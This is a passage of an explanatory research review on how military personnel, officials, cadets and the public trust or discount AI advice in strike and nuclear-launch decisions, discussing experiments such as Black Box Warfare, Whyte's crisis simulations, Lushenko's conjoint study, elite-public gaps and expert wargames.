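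Neither study involved a nuclear choice, but each resembles the situation of a different person in a nuclear warning system. An officer who checks sensor data in seconds has a task close to the one in Horowitz and Kahn's study. A president who receives a finished assessment is more like Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts, and the consequences of a mistaken strike would be far worse. The reasoning above suggests that a president would be especially reluctant to act on an assessment known to come from AI.

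That reluctance depends on the president knowing where the assessment came from. An officer might accept an algorithm's reading of the sensors and report it upwards as the warning centre's own judgement. The president would then trust it as they would a human analyst's assessment, without the caution that the experts showed.

### Comparisons since 2025

A more recent study suggests that the amount of supporting information also affects how people treat the source. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post by a security technologist, highlights the study, which found that trust in military AI varies with people's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information the interface provides. According to a reader's comment under the post, two of the study's experiments compare AI with human analysts in scenarios about military strikes, and people generally trusted the AI more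 in targeting decisions when they could see more about its inputs. This fits the idea that experts who hold back from AI intelligence do so partly because they can't inspect it. However, a reader's comment is weak evidence, and the scenarios concern conventional targets.

Outside the military, the AI label can make people more receptive. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes research in which people were more open to opposing political views when the researchers attributed the arguments to AI, which participants saw as more objective. Someone deciding on a strike has more at stake than a voter reading an argument about taxes, and may want a person's judgement before acting even if they consider the AI objective.

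Other recent work doesn't compare AI with human sources. Christopher Whyte, a security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, the simulations compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported the decision and one in which AI had the authority to decide. This design can show what happens when an unfamiliar technology enters a crisis, but not whether the professionals would have reacted the same way to a new team of human advisers.

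## What do military officers and security officials do with AI advice?

In experiments, Israeli military personnel approved fewer strikes when the intelligence came from an AI aid than when it came from people. Security professionals worked normally with an AI assistant but hesitated when AI had the authority to act. US officers trusted AI systems less if the systems killed civilians or ran without human control. None of the participants faced a nuclear choice, and some studies measured what people did while others measured only what they said they would trust.

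### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the study of military AI that Schneier highlighted, appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran it with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross, also of Haifa. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces, they rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting aid and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

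The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* initially left open two possible outcomes. Personnel might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who would answer for a mistake.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky does not give the size of the gap and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

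The previous section's explanation of why experts discount AI intelligence also predicts this pattern. The hypothetical officer there put the chance of a genuine threat at 70 percent after an algorithm's report and 85 percent after the same report from a trained analyst. If few civilians are near the target and the officer considers a mistaken strike 1.5 times as bad as failing to strike a genuine threat, the officer needs to be 60 percent sure (1.5 divided by 2.5), and either report is enough. With many civilians nearby, a mistake might seem four times as bad, which raises the requirement to 80 percent, and only the analyst's report is enough. If a mistake seemed nine times as bad, the requirement would be 90 percent and neither report would be enough, so the source would again make no difference to the decision.

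A nuclear launch could fall at either end of this range. A president who considers a mistaken launch far worse than a missed attack would not act on a single report, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. But a president who fears losing the country's land-based missiles within minutes might consider the two errors equally bad. That president would need to be only 50 percent sure that an attack was real, and the algorithm's report would be enough. The Israeli experiments can't show which case applies, because the risk of harming civilians makes acting wrongly worse but not waiting, while a missile alert makes both worse.

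### When the aid shows its evidence

The researchers also gave participants more detailed information about the proposed strikes, which a reader's comment under Schneier's post describes as three points of source data in each scenario. Shereshevsky reports that the added detail eliminated the gap in how participants responded to AI and human intelligence. According to the abstract, however, features that explain the AI's recommendation only "reduced" algorithm aversion.

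The cautious version is easier to defend because the experiments could have missed a small preference for human analysts. If the 2,015 participants were divided evenly between the two experiments and then between the two sources, and each made one decision, each group would have about 500 people. An estimated gap of zero would then have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 percentage points either way. The estimate would be more precise if each person judged several strikes.

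Explanations can close the gap without increasing trust in the AI. Suppose the explanation includes source data that are three times as likely to appear if the target is genuine as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the data raise the officer's estimate from 70 to about 88 percent after the algorithm's report, and from 85 to about 94 percent after the analyst's. Both estimates now exceed the 80 percent needed for approval, so the officer approves the strike either way, while still considering the algorithm less reliable.

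If an AI aid lists the phone records from which it inferred that someone is a fighter, the officer can check whether they support the inference. But the records are not independent evidence, so an officer who treats them as further confirmation of the AI's conclusion counts them twice and becomes overconfident.

More approvals are an improvement only if the extra strikes are justified. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which suggests that participants did more than comply. A direct test would include some recommendations that the source data contradict. Explanations that helped people judge would raise approvals of sound recommendations and lower approvals of unsound ones, while explanations that merely made the aid more persuasive would raise both.

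Showing people the evidence may also help little if they have no time to weigh it. Burga's participants could read all the evidence behind the false nuclear warning, but they had to rush, and some launched anyway.

Among the Israeli participants, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, according to the same reader's comment. If that is right, approvals could depend on the population from which an army recruits its officers as well as on the design of its software.

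### Who has the authority

In "Bolts from the blue", an article in *International Relations*, Christopher Whyte compares how professionals behave in crises with no AI, with an AI aid and with AI in charge.

The VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, reports that participants behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis when AI was a tactical aid. When AI was in charge of several aspects of the response, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence, which takes time that a leader facing missiles may not have. The school does not report the size of these effects.

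Whyte attributes the hesitation to uncertainty about what the system can do, who commands it and who is morally responsible for what it does. He concludes that exposure to the technology would not be enough to remove this uncertainty. An officer who has used a system for years may know its capabilities well but not who would face an inquiry if it attacked the wrong ship.

Government promises to keep a human in the loop would rule out the arrangement under which Whyte's professionals hesitated and allow the one under which they behaved as usual. Whether that is reassuring depends on the quality of the advice. Their normal behaviour shows that the aid did not unsettle them, but not whether they would have caught a false warning. To test that, Whyte would have needed to give some participants bad advice and count how many followed it.

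Another Whyte study, *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), is easy to confuse with this one because it also has three conditions and produced a similar result. It is not evidence about AI advice, though, because the AI in its scenario belonged to the attacker. The participants were professionals in homeland security and emergency management. In the scenario, a foreign government interfered in an election in their own country. Human hackers ran the operation in one version, AI assisted the hackers in another, and a "strategic" AI program directed the attack in the third.

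The professionals who faced the AI-directed attack doubted their training, hesitated and requested more intelligence than the others, according to the VCU Wilder School. Those who faced AI-assisted hackers generally followed their training. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely took risks and acted against their training. Whyte considers this the most worrying result. But he measured the belief rather than assigning it at random, so another trait, such as a general taste for risk, might explain both the belief and the recklessness.

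The school reports almost 700 professionals from the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Slovenia, but the journal abstract describes decision-makers "from across the United States". Both could be right if the article used only the American part of a larger group, though Whyte's abstract does not mention one. Until someone resolves this, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence that the effect holds across countries. Whyte's two articles may also share participants, so their similar results may not independently confirm each other.

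Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts favoured retaliation more when a rival's accident involved an AI weapon, but Whyte's professionals reacted to a rival's AI in the opposite direction. Differences between the scenarios could explain this. In the accident, troops had already died and the experts knew how. In Whyte's scenario, an unfamiliar program was directing election interference that was still under way, so the professionals had more reason to find out what was happening before responding.

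### What US officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on which features would make senior officers trust a military AI system. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College ran it in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. In a conjoint experiment, each respondent sees a series of invented profiles, in this case of AI systems, with every feature set at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can average across the profiles to estimate how much each feature changes the answers.

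Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally powerful adversary. The officers rated nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Lushenko converted the ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25. The table gives the clearest effects, converted back into steps.

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
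|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Lowest toll to highest | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | Moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Regulation | None to international | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | Shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Purpose | Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium to high | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust almost three times as much as any other feature in the table. Average trust was 0.47 at the highest death toll, just below the midpoint of the scale, and 0.59 even for fully autonomous systems. So the officers leaned towards trusting most of the systems Lushenko described, including kinds they liked less. Whether the AI was on the ground, in the air or in space made no meaningful difference, nor did whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology.

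The officers put the most trust, 0.68, in systems that shared control between human and machine, and less in manually operated ones. They objected most strongly to full autonomy when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", which fits the hesitation that Whyte observed when AI was in charge.

Lushenko emphasises international regulation, but trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for oversight of some kind than for international oversight in particular. Lushenko also raises the possibility that officers may value international rules and approval by Congress partly because they spread the blame when something goes wrong.

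The sample was small, but Lushenko partly offset this by collecting nine ratings from each officer. He also used the same scenario at the start and end of the exercise, and the answers agreed 87 percent of the time. This suggests that the officers had fairly stable views and were not clicking at random.

Lushenko's article is about AI in strategic decisions, but the respondents may not have been rating AI for that use. The scenario described an army technology with a purpose such as strikes, communications or protection, and did not mention a president or general receiving advice on whether to go to war. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, and invites researchers who disagree to write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

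The officers also knew each system's results before they rated it, but a leader has to decide whether to trust an aid before knowing how many people will die. A low rating for a system that killed many civilians may reflect disapproval of the outcome as much as doubt about the machine. Lushenko did not vary whether the AI explained itself, so his results cannot confirm the effect of explanations found in the Israeli study.

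### From stated trust to observed reliance

People can distrust a machine and still follow its advice because they are tired or their superiors expect it, and they can ignore a machine they rate highly. One officer in Lushenko's study wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but researchers can't tell from a rating scale how that officer would respond to an AI warning on a night shift.

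The Israeli study comes closer to observing reliance because participants approved or rejected simulated strikes. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, recorded an even more direct response. In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared with a firearm or a harmless object such as a camera. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders required them to identify hostile intent first.

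Some clips carried labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

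In one series of clips, trainees were much less likely to choose correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper footage imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when he held a rifle and about 29 percent when he held a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label did not detectably reduce this error.

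But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given the standard error, the labels in that footage could have raised or lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points in cases where the trainees were otherwise equally likely to be right or wrong. The trainees could also see the scene for themselves, whereas a president who receives a missile warning depends entirely on what sensors and officers report. The Israeli participants, who judged targets from intelligence, were closer to a president's position in that respect.

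Reports from the war in Gaza describe much heavier reliance on AI than either experiment found. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call about Lavender, a system that identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said that checking a proposed target took about 20 seconds and that "I had zero added value as a human", according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). Sources also said an internal assessment found that about one in ten identifications was wrong, but nobody has independently audited that error rate. The Israeli military disputes the account, saying that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must investigate suggested targets independently.

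The officers' accounts and the Israeli experiments could both be accurate, because the experiments compared trust in AI with trust in human analysts and did not test whether either was warranted. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and that personnel approve 70 when the intelligence comes from analysts and 60 when it comes from AI. They trust the AI less than the analysts, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes based on its intelligence.

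Experiments also differ from real operations because participants know that researchers are watching and have no queue of hundreds of targets or commander demanding more. Personnel who reject AI recommendations more often may still carry out more strikes overall if the AI proposes enough targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80 percent of the analysts' targets and 60 percent of the AI's, strikes would rise from 80 to 10,950. Similarly, a missile-warning aid that raised many more alarms could cause more mistaken escalation even if officers doubted each alarm more.

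The participants' caution also depended on knowing which intelligence came from AI. In Israel, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived, according to the NZ Herald.

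## Can members of the public stand in for the people who would decide?

Experiments on the public can often show which way AI advice pushes people, but they are a poor guide to how many leaders would follow it. In surveys, officials are more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. When researchers gave trainee officers and civilians the same AI advice about a conventional target, the trainees followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did.

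A president and a few advisers would decide on a US nuclear launch, but most of Burga's participants were laypeople, and Horowitz and Kahn surveyed ordinary adults. Researchers study the public because online panels can supply thousands of people, while senior officials are few and hard to reach. Some instead use an elite sample of people who make policy or advise on it, such as legislators, officials, senior officers and security experts.

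### A lower starting point or a weaker response

Suppose researchers also gave officials the invented missile survey from the first section, in which either human analysts or an AI system judged an attack to be real. The officials could differ from the public in two ways.

| Group | Retaliate on human analysts' judgement | Retaliate on AI's judgement | Effect of the AI source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
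| Officials with a lower baseline | 5% | 15% | +10 points |
| Officials with a weaker response | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

A baseline gap is a difference in how people choose without the feature under test. The officials in the second row are much less willing to retaliate than the public, but the AI source shifts their choices by the same amount, so the public experiment predicted its effect correctly. A treatment gap is a difference in how much the feature changes people's choices and, unlike a baseline gap, it undermines the experiment's finding about AI. The officials in the third row make the same choices as the public without the AI source, but adding it barely changes what they choose.

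If officials and the public launch at different rates without AI advice, it is still hard to apply the size of an effect found in the public to officials. In Burga's nuclear experiment, a false warning from an AI with a good record raised the launch rate from 8.8 to 31.4 percent. Suppose only 2 percent of officials would launch without AI advice. If the false warning added the same 22.6 points, about 25 percent of them would launch. If it instead multiplied the odds of launching (the chance of launching divided by the chance of holding fire) by the same factor of 4.7, only about 9 percent would. Both calculations assume that officials respond as strongly as Burga's participants did, and his data don't show which is right. The problem is worst when the baseline is close to zero, as one hopes it is for a nuclear launch.

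### How often elites and the public respond differently

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and compared the effects in the two groups. The effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 11.7 percent, after a correction for the large number of tests. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined his analysis in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* and report that this result survived many robustness tests, which repeat an analysis under different assumptions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) add in *Out of the Loop* that in more than 98 percent of Kertzer's comparisons, the direction of the effect did not differ between the groups.

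These numbers support the use of public samples, but elite samples are often too small to reveal a moderate treatment gap. If an experiment has 500 citizens and 50 officials in each group, and about 30 percent of people choose to retaliate, the standard error of the difference between the citizens' effect and the officials' effect is nearly 10 points. The two measured effects would then have to differ by about 19 points for the gap to be significant. An AI warning could add 10 points among citizens and nothing among officials, and researchers would usually find no significant gap. Kertzer's count therefore shows that large treatment gaps are uncommon, but it can't rule out smaller ones.

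Kertzer also argues that researchers misunderstand why elites and the public hold different attitudes. The abstract of an early version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of these gaps to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. Legislators tend to be older and better educated than the public, and more of them are men. If older, educated men in the general population hold much the same views as legislators, the gap comes from these demographic differences rather than from experience in office. Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing elites with members of the public of similar age, sex and education.

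Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found a similar result in domestic politics. Across five experiments, local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. This may not carry over to nuclear crises, because members of the public have opinions about parties and practice in choosing between them, but few have ever thought about what to do in the minutes after a missile warning.

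### Are nuclear weapons an exception?

An influential 2013 experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested that elites might not differ dramatically from the public in their views on nuclear weapons. Later work has found significant gaps, according to *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025), which cites, among others, a comparison of German citizens and members of parliament in *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022). British citizens and parliamentarians also differed substantially in their support for nuclear and chemical strikes, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*. The elites strongly opposed using nuclear weapons even when a nuclear strike offered major military advantages over a conventional one.

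These surveys mostly concern baseline willingness to launch. They suggest that senior officials would probably be less likely to launch than Burga's participants were, with or without AI. They don't show whether a false AI warning would affect officials less than it affected the participants.

Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the baseline gap between the public and national security elites exists because most people rarely think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. He describes public support for nuclear use as alarmingly high and malleable. If people's views move easily because they rest on little knowledge, a confident AI warning should move the public further than it moves officials, and Burga's 22.6-point effect would overstate the effect on professionals. But an official who knows how little time a president would have might take a warning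 of attack more seriously than a layperson does.

Smetana and colleagues' experiment shows that a baseline gap can exist without much of a treatment gap. They asked members of the British parliament and policy staff in the US and British governments to imagine being national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran kills thousands of troops from the adviser's country with missiles and chemical weapons, and participants said how likely they were to recommend a nuclear response. The researchers randomly varied whether a fictional poll taken before the attack showed 81 percent of the public supporting or opposing nuclear retaliation for chemical weapons use.

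| Sample | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public opposed | Likely to advise a nuclear strike, public in favour | Effect of the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government employees (420) | 34% | 57% | +23 points |
| UK government employees (406) | 26% | 42% | +16 points |
| UK members of parliament (103) | 19% | 35% | +16 points |

When the public opposed a strike, the parliamentarians were 7 points less likely than the British government employees to advise one, but the poll shifted both groups' answers by 16 points. The effect among parliamentarians fell just short of statistical significance, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. Smetana and colleagues note that similar studies of support for conventional military action found effects of 15 to 19 points among Israeli legislators, British parliamentarians and US officers.

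The poll had a weaker effect when the enemy had already used nuclear weapons. In a scenario where North Korea struck an aircraft carrier group and a South Korean port, public support raised the share of participants likely to advise nuclear retaliation by 9 to 11 points, but this was statistically significant only among British government employees. The same group can respond differently to the same information in different crises, so researchers who find that the public and officials respond alike to a naval clash can't assume they would also respond alike to incoming missiles.

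The experiment also gives a separate reason to study the public. If public opinion influences advisers, public views on nuclear use matter even when officials think differently. That argument applies to long-standing attitudes, such as whether a chemical attack would justify a nuclear reply, but it has little bearing on AI advice in a missile alert because nobody would have time to ask the public whether the machine was right.

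### Members of parliament and an automated threat

Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz put the same question about nuclear automation to the public and to politicians in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of *Out of the Loop*. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

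In the control version, Russia makes the threat and humans keep control of the weapons. In the treatment version, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and US intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether Britain should join in using missiles or strike aircraft anyway, which measures whether the threat works.

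The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first, the treatment text stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped that sentence from the second and third because a human might be able to override a real system.

| Sample | Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing Putin's line | Estimated chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
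| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | More than 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower, but not significantly | Higher with automation |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without (not significant) | About 9 points lower with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without (not significant) |

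Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the parliamentarians. This looks like a real difference between the groups, but they took slightly different tests. Each member of the public read one of the two explicit nuclear threats, while each parliamentarian read both in random order, which yields more information from a small sample. People who see both versions may repeat their first answer to appear consistent, which would hide an effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same parliamentarians changed their answers about whether to cross the line. The softer wording can't explain the difference either, since the second public sample also read it and found the automated threat more credible.

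Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was in control, even if their best guess was the same. Nobody can bargain with a computer, and a person who is unsure about the risk of nuclear war may prefer to back down. Or the parliamentarians may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The researchers did not test either explanation.

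Results from the public samples would correctly predict that automation makes parliamentarians less willing to confront Russia, but not why. The public believed that the machine made a nuclear strike more likely, and in the first sample this belief accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on support for crossing the line. The parliamentarians became more cautious without believing this, so a government that reassured its politicians about the probability of a Russian launch might not change their minds.

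Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the evidence on credibility is mixed. They find some evidence in all three samples that a state could gain from automating its threats, but they take the parliamentarians' unchanged estimates as a sign that the incentive to do so is limited. Politicians' answers carry more weight here because politicians influence a country's response more directly than the public does. But most members of parliament are not nuclear experts, and the prime minister, not parliament, would authorise a British launch.

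The study also doesn't directly measure whether politicians would follow an AI's advice, because the parliamentarians judged how dangerous a Russian system was, not whether to believe a British one. Someone who fears that Russia's system might launch by mistake could still accept a British system's report of incoming missiles. The experiment is useful here because it tests whether a public sample predicts how politicians react to AI in a nuclear crisis, and the answer depends on which reaction researchers measure.

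### Cadets and members of the public

The closest comparison for AI advice itself is Kahn and colleagues' study of West Point cadets, who did the same conventional aircraft task as respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the visible features of the aircraft.

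| Measure | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Automation bias, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted for participants' characteristics) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public are the more useful measure of automation bias, because they count only the rounds in which it was possible. Their 95 percent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 percent and 15 to 21 percent, do not overlap. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

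The nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. But their counts are about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. In that case, some of the supposed aversion would be agreement with the algorithm, and the rate could not rise much above 50 percent for any group, because the advice was right in only about half of the rounds. The cadets were much better at the task, so being right the first time would push their rate towards that limit. Similar rates could therefore hide a difference in how often the two groups rejected advice they needed.

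Other results help to separate baseline differences between cadets and the public from differences in how they respond to a treatment. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public overall, whoever advised them. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made no significant difference among the cadets or the comparable young civilians, so the civilians were a good substitute on that question. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference among the civilians. Researchers who had studied only those civilians would have concluded that evidence of testing does not affect how people use advice, which was not true of the cadets.

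Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to testing as a sign of better calibration, but the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point selects its students, and people who seek a military career may differ from their peers before any training. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give it to some cadets at random and delay it for others.

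The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They averaged 0.41 on a scale of AI background from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the public, and 14 percent of them answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, which almost nobody in the original survey did. They were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but they worried more about its dangers and doubted that it was more accurate than people.

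Yet once the researchers accounted for the difference between the two samples, neither a person's AI background nor their trust in AI, practice score, age or sex significantly predicted automation bias. That weakens the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets from automation bias, although a short questionnaire may not capture what they had learned about using AI.

The comparison also did not control for several differences between the groups. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the cadets took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little, partly because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology.

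Effort may matter more. The public did little better than guessing even in the untimed practice rounds, so some may not have been trying. People who answer at random have little reason to defend their first answer. The cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the available course points for completing the survey, and they expected to use such systems in combat one day. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of both skill and effort.

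Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, not whether people overlook a threat when the system raises no alarm. They also warn that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, so even an officer who resists automation bias would be under orders to act as if biased.

The cadets in the study were about 23 years old on average, and a commander who briefs the president has decades more experience. That experience might make commanders quicker to spot a false alarm, or more confident in a system that has worked well for them for years. Kahn and colleagues call for repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers.

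If military training reduces automation bias, it would protect the officers who assess a warning more than the person who decides how to respond. A US president needs no military experience, and neither Joe Biden nor Donald Trump served in the armed forces. In that respect the president may resemble the public sample more than the cadets, and would depend on advisers to catch the machine's errors.

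## What happens when groups of experts play a crisis with AI in it?

The advisers who might catch an AI's error before a president acted on it would work as a group, and groups can behave differently from people who answer alone. In reported crisis games, experts questioned AI advisers closely and had more confidence in human ones. In a randomised game about a conventional clash between nuclear powers, players who did not know what a rival's AI could do hit back harder than players who did. In a large nuclear wargame, some teams that feared losing control of their weapons chose to automate the launch. But no known published game compares teams with and without AI advice in a nuclear crisis.

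### What a group can show

Survey respondents can't argue with each other. Suppose five officials receive an AI warning of an attack, and four of them would believe it if asked alone. In one group, the fifth points out that the radar shows nothing, and the others change their minds. In another, the fifth is the most junior person and keeps quiet. The groups reach opposite decisions, although a survey would have recorded four believers out of five in both.

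Games can also include an opponent who reacts. Players facing a live team can raise the alert level and watch the other side do the same, which Burga's participants could not do with North Korea. But every live opponent reacts differently, so two groups that start in the same crisis soon face different ones, and researchers can no longer compare the groups. Both randomised games described below omit a live opponent for this or a similar reason.

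An AI opponent might be a compromise, since it could respond to each move while following the same instructions in every game. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report by George Mason University's National Security Institute on a wargame about the Arctic, explores this use of AI. It concludes that a credible AI adversary would need transparent decision logic and a detailed account of its strategic aims, and that future systems should reflect leadership, institutional constraints and strategic culture.

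### A rival with unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 as a randomised trial. Each of the 29 players had at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, they played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The players did not know that the designers had scripted Purple State to escalate regardless of Green State's moves.

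The designers randomly assigned players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple State had AI but not how the state used it. Neither group received advice from an AI system, so the games are evidence about reactions to a rival's AI, not about decision aids.

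| Round | Purple State's move | Main measures | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provokes a crisis with Orange State | Each player's three responses from a menu of 24, graded 1 to 6 for escalation | Not significant |
| 2 | Strikes an airfield and a naval base, killing four Green State advisers | Military response, part of the rival's network to attack, and estimated risk of nuclear escalation | Not significant |
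| 3 | Launches wide conventional strikes, hitting early-warning radars and satellites, and threatens nuclear use | The same as in round 2 | More aggressive conventional response when the rival's AI was unknown; no significant difference in estimated nuclear risk |

In the third round, players who had the estimate chose limited strikes. They said they were signalling to the rival's algorithms as well as its leaders, and wanted to leave a way out. Players without the estimate argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a conventional strike hard enough to stop the war from growing. Some players in the games also worried that attacking the rival's communications would leave its AI with outdated information and worsen its advice.

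CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups and reported only this one as statistically significant. If knowing about the rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). The players also talked to each other before choosing, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole room. If each game had two rooms, there were four in total. Even if both rooms without the estimate were more aggressive than both rooms with it, that order would occur by chance one time in six.

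The nonsignificant results are also weak evidence. With about 14 players in each group, if about half of players chose a particular response, the share choosing it would have to differ by roughly 36 percentage points between groups to be significant. CSIS nevertheless presents the first-round result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The games could not test that view because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without it.

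### An AI adviser at the table

An exercise at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, came closer to testing an AI decision aid. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe it in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. Technology and regional experts responded to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences.

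The experts immediately asked about the AI system and wanted to know why it made its recommendations before trusting them. They also wanted to weigh those recommendations against the views of the human experts present. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that the AI became another source of advice that the group had to learn to trust, like any other, and that it could slow the discussion down.

The exercise had no control group, so it can't show that the experts treated the AI differently from a person. They might have questioned an unfamiliar military planner just as closely. It also can't show that the assistant changed the group's decision, because no similar group played without it. The organisers had invited the experts to think about AI in a crisis, which would encourage them to ask about it, but officials who use the same software every day might not ask.

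Chivvis and Kavanagh also say that an AI adviser might suggest options nobody had considered, or challenge an assumption everyone shared. But if people thought it was all-knowing, an analyst might hesitate to contradict it. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. These are ideas about what could happen in a real crisis, so they are weaker evidence than the questions the experts actually asked.

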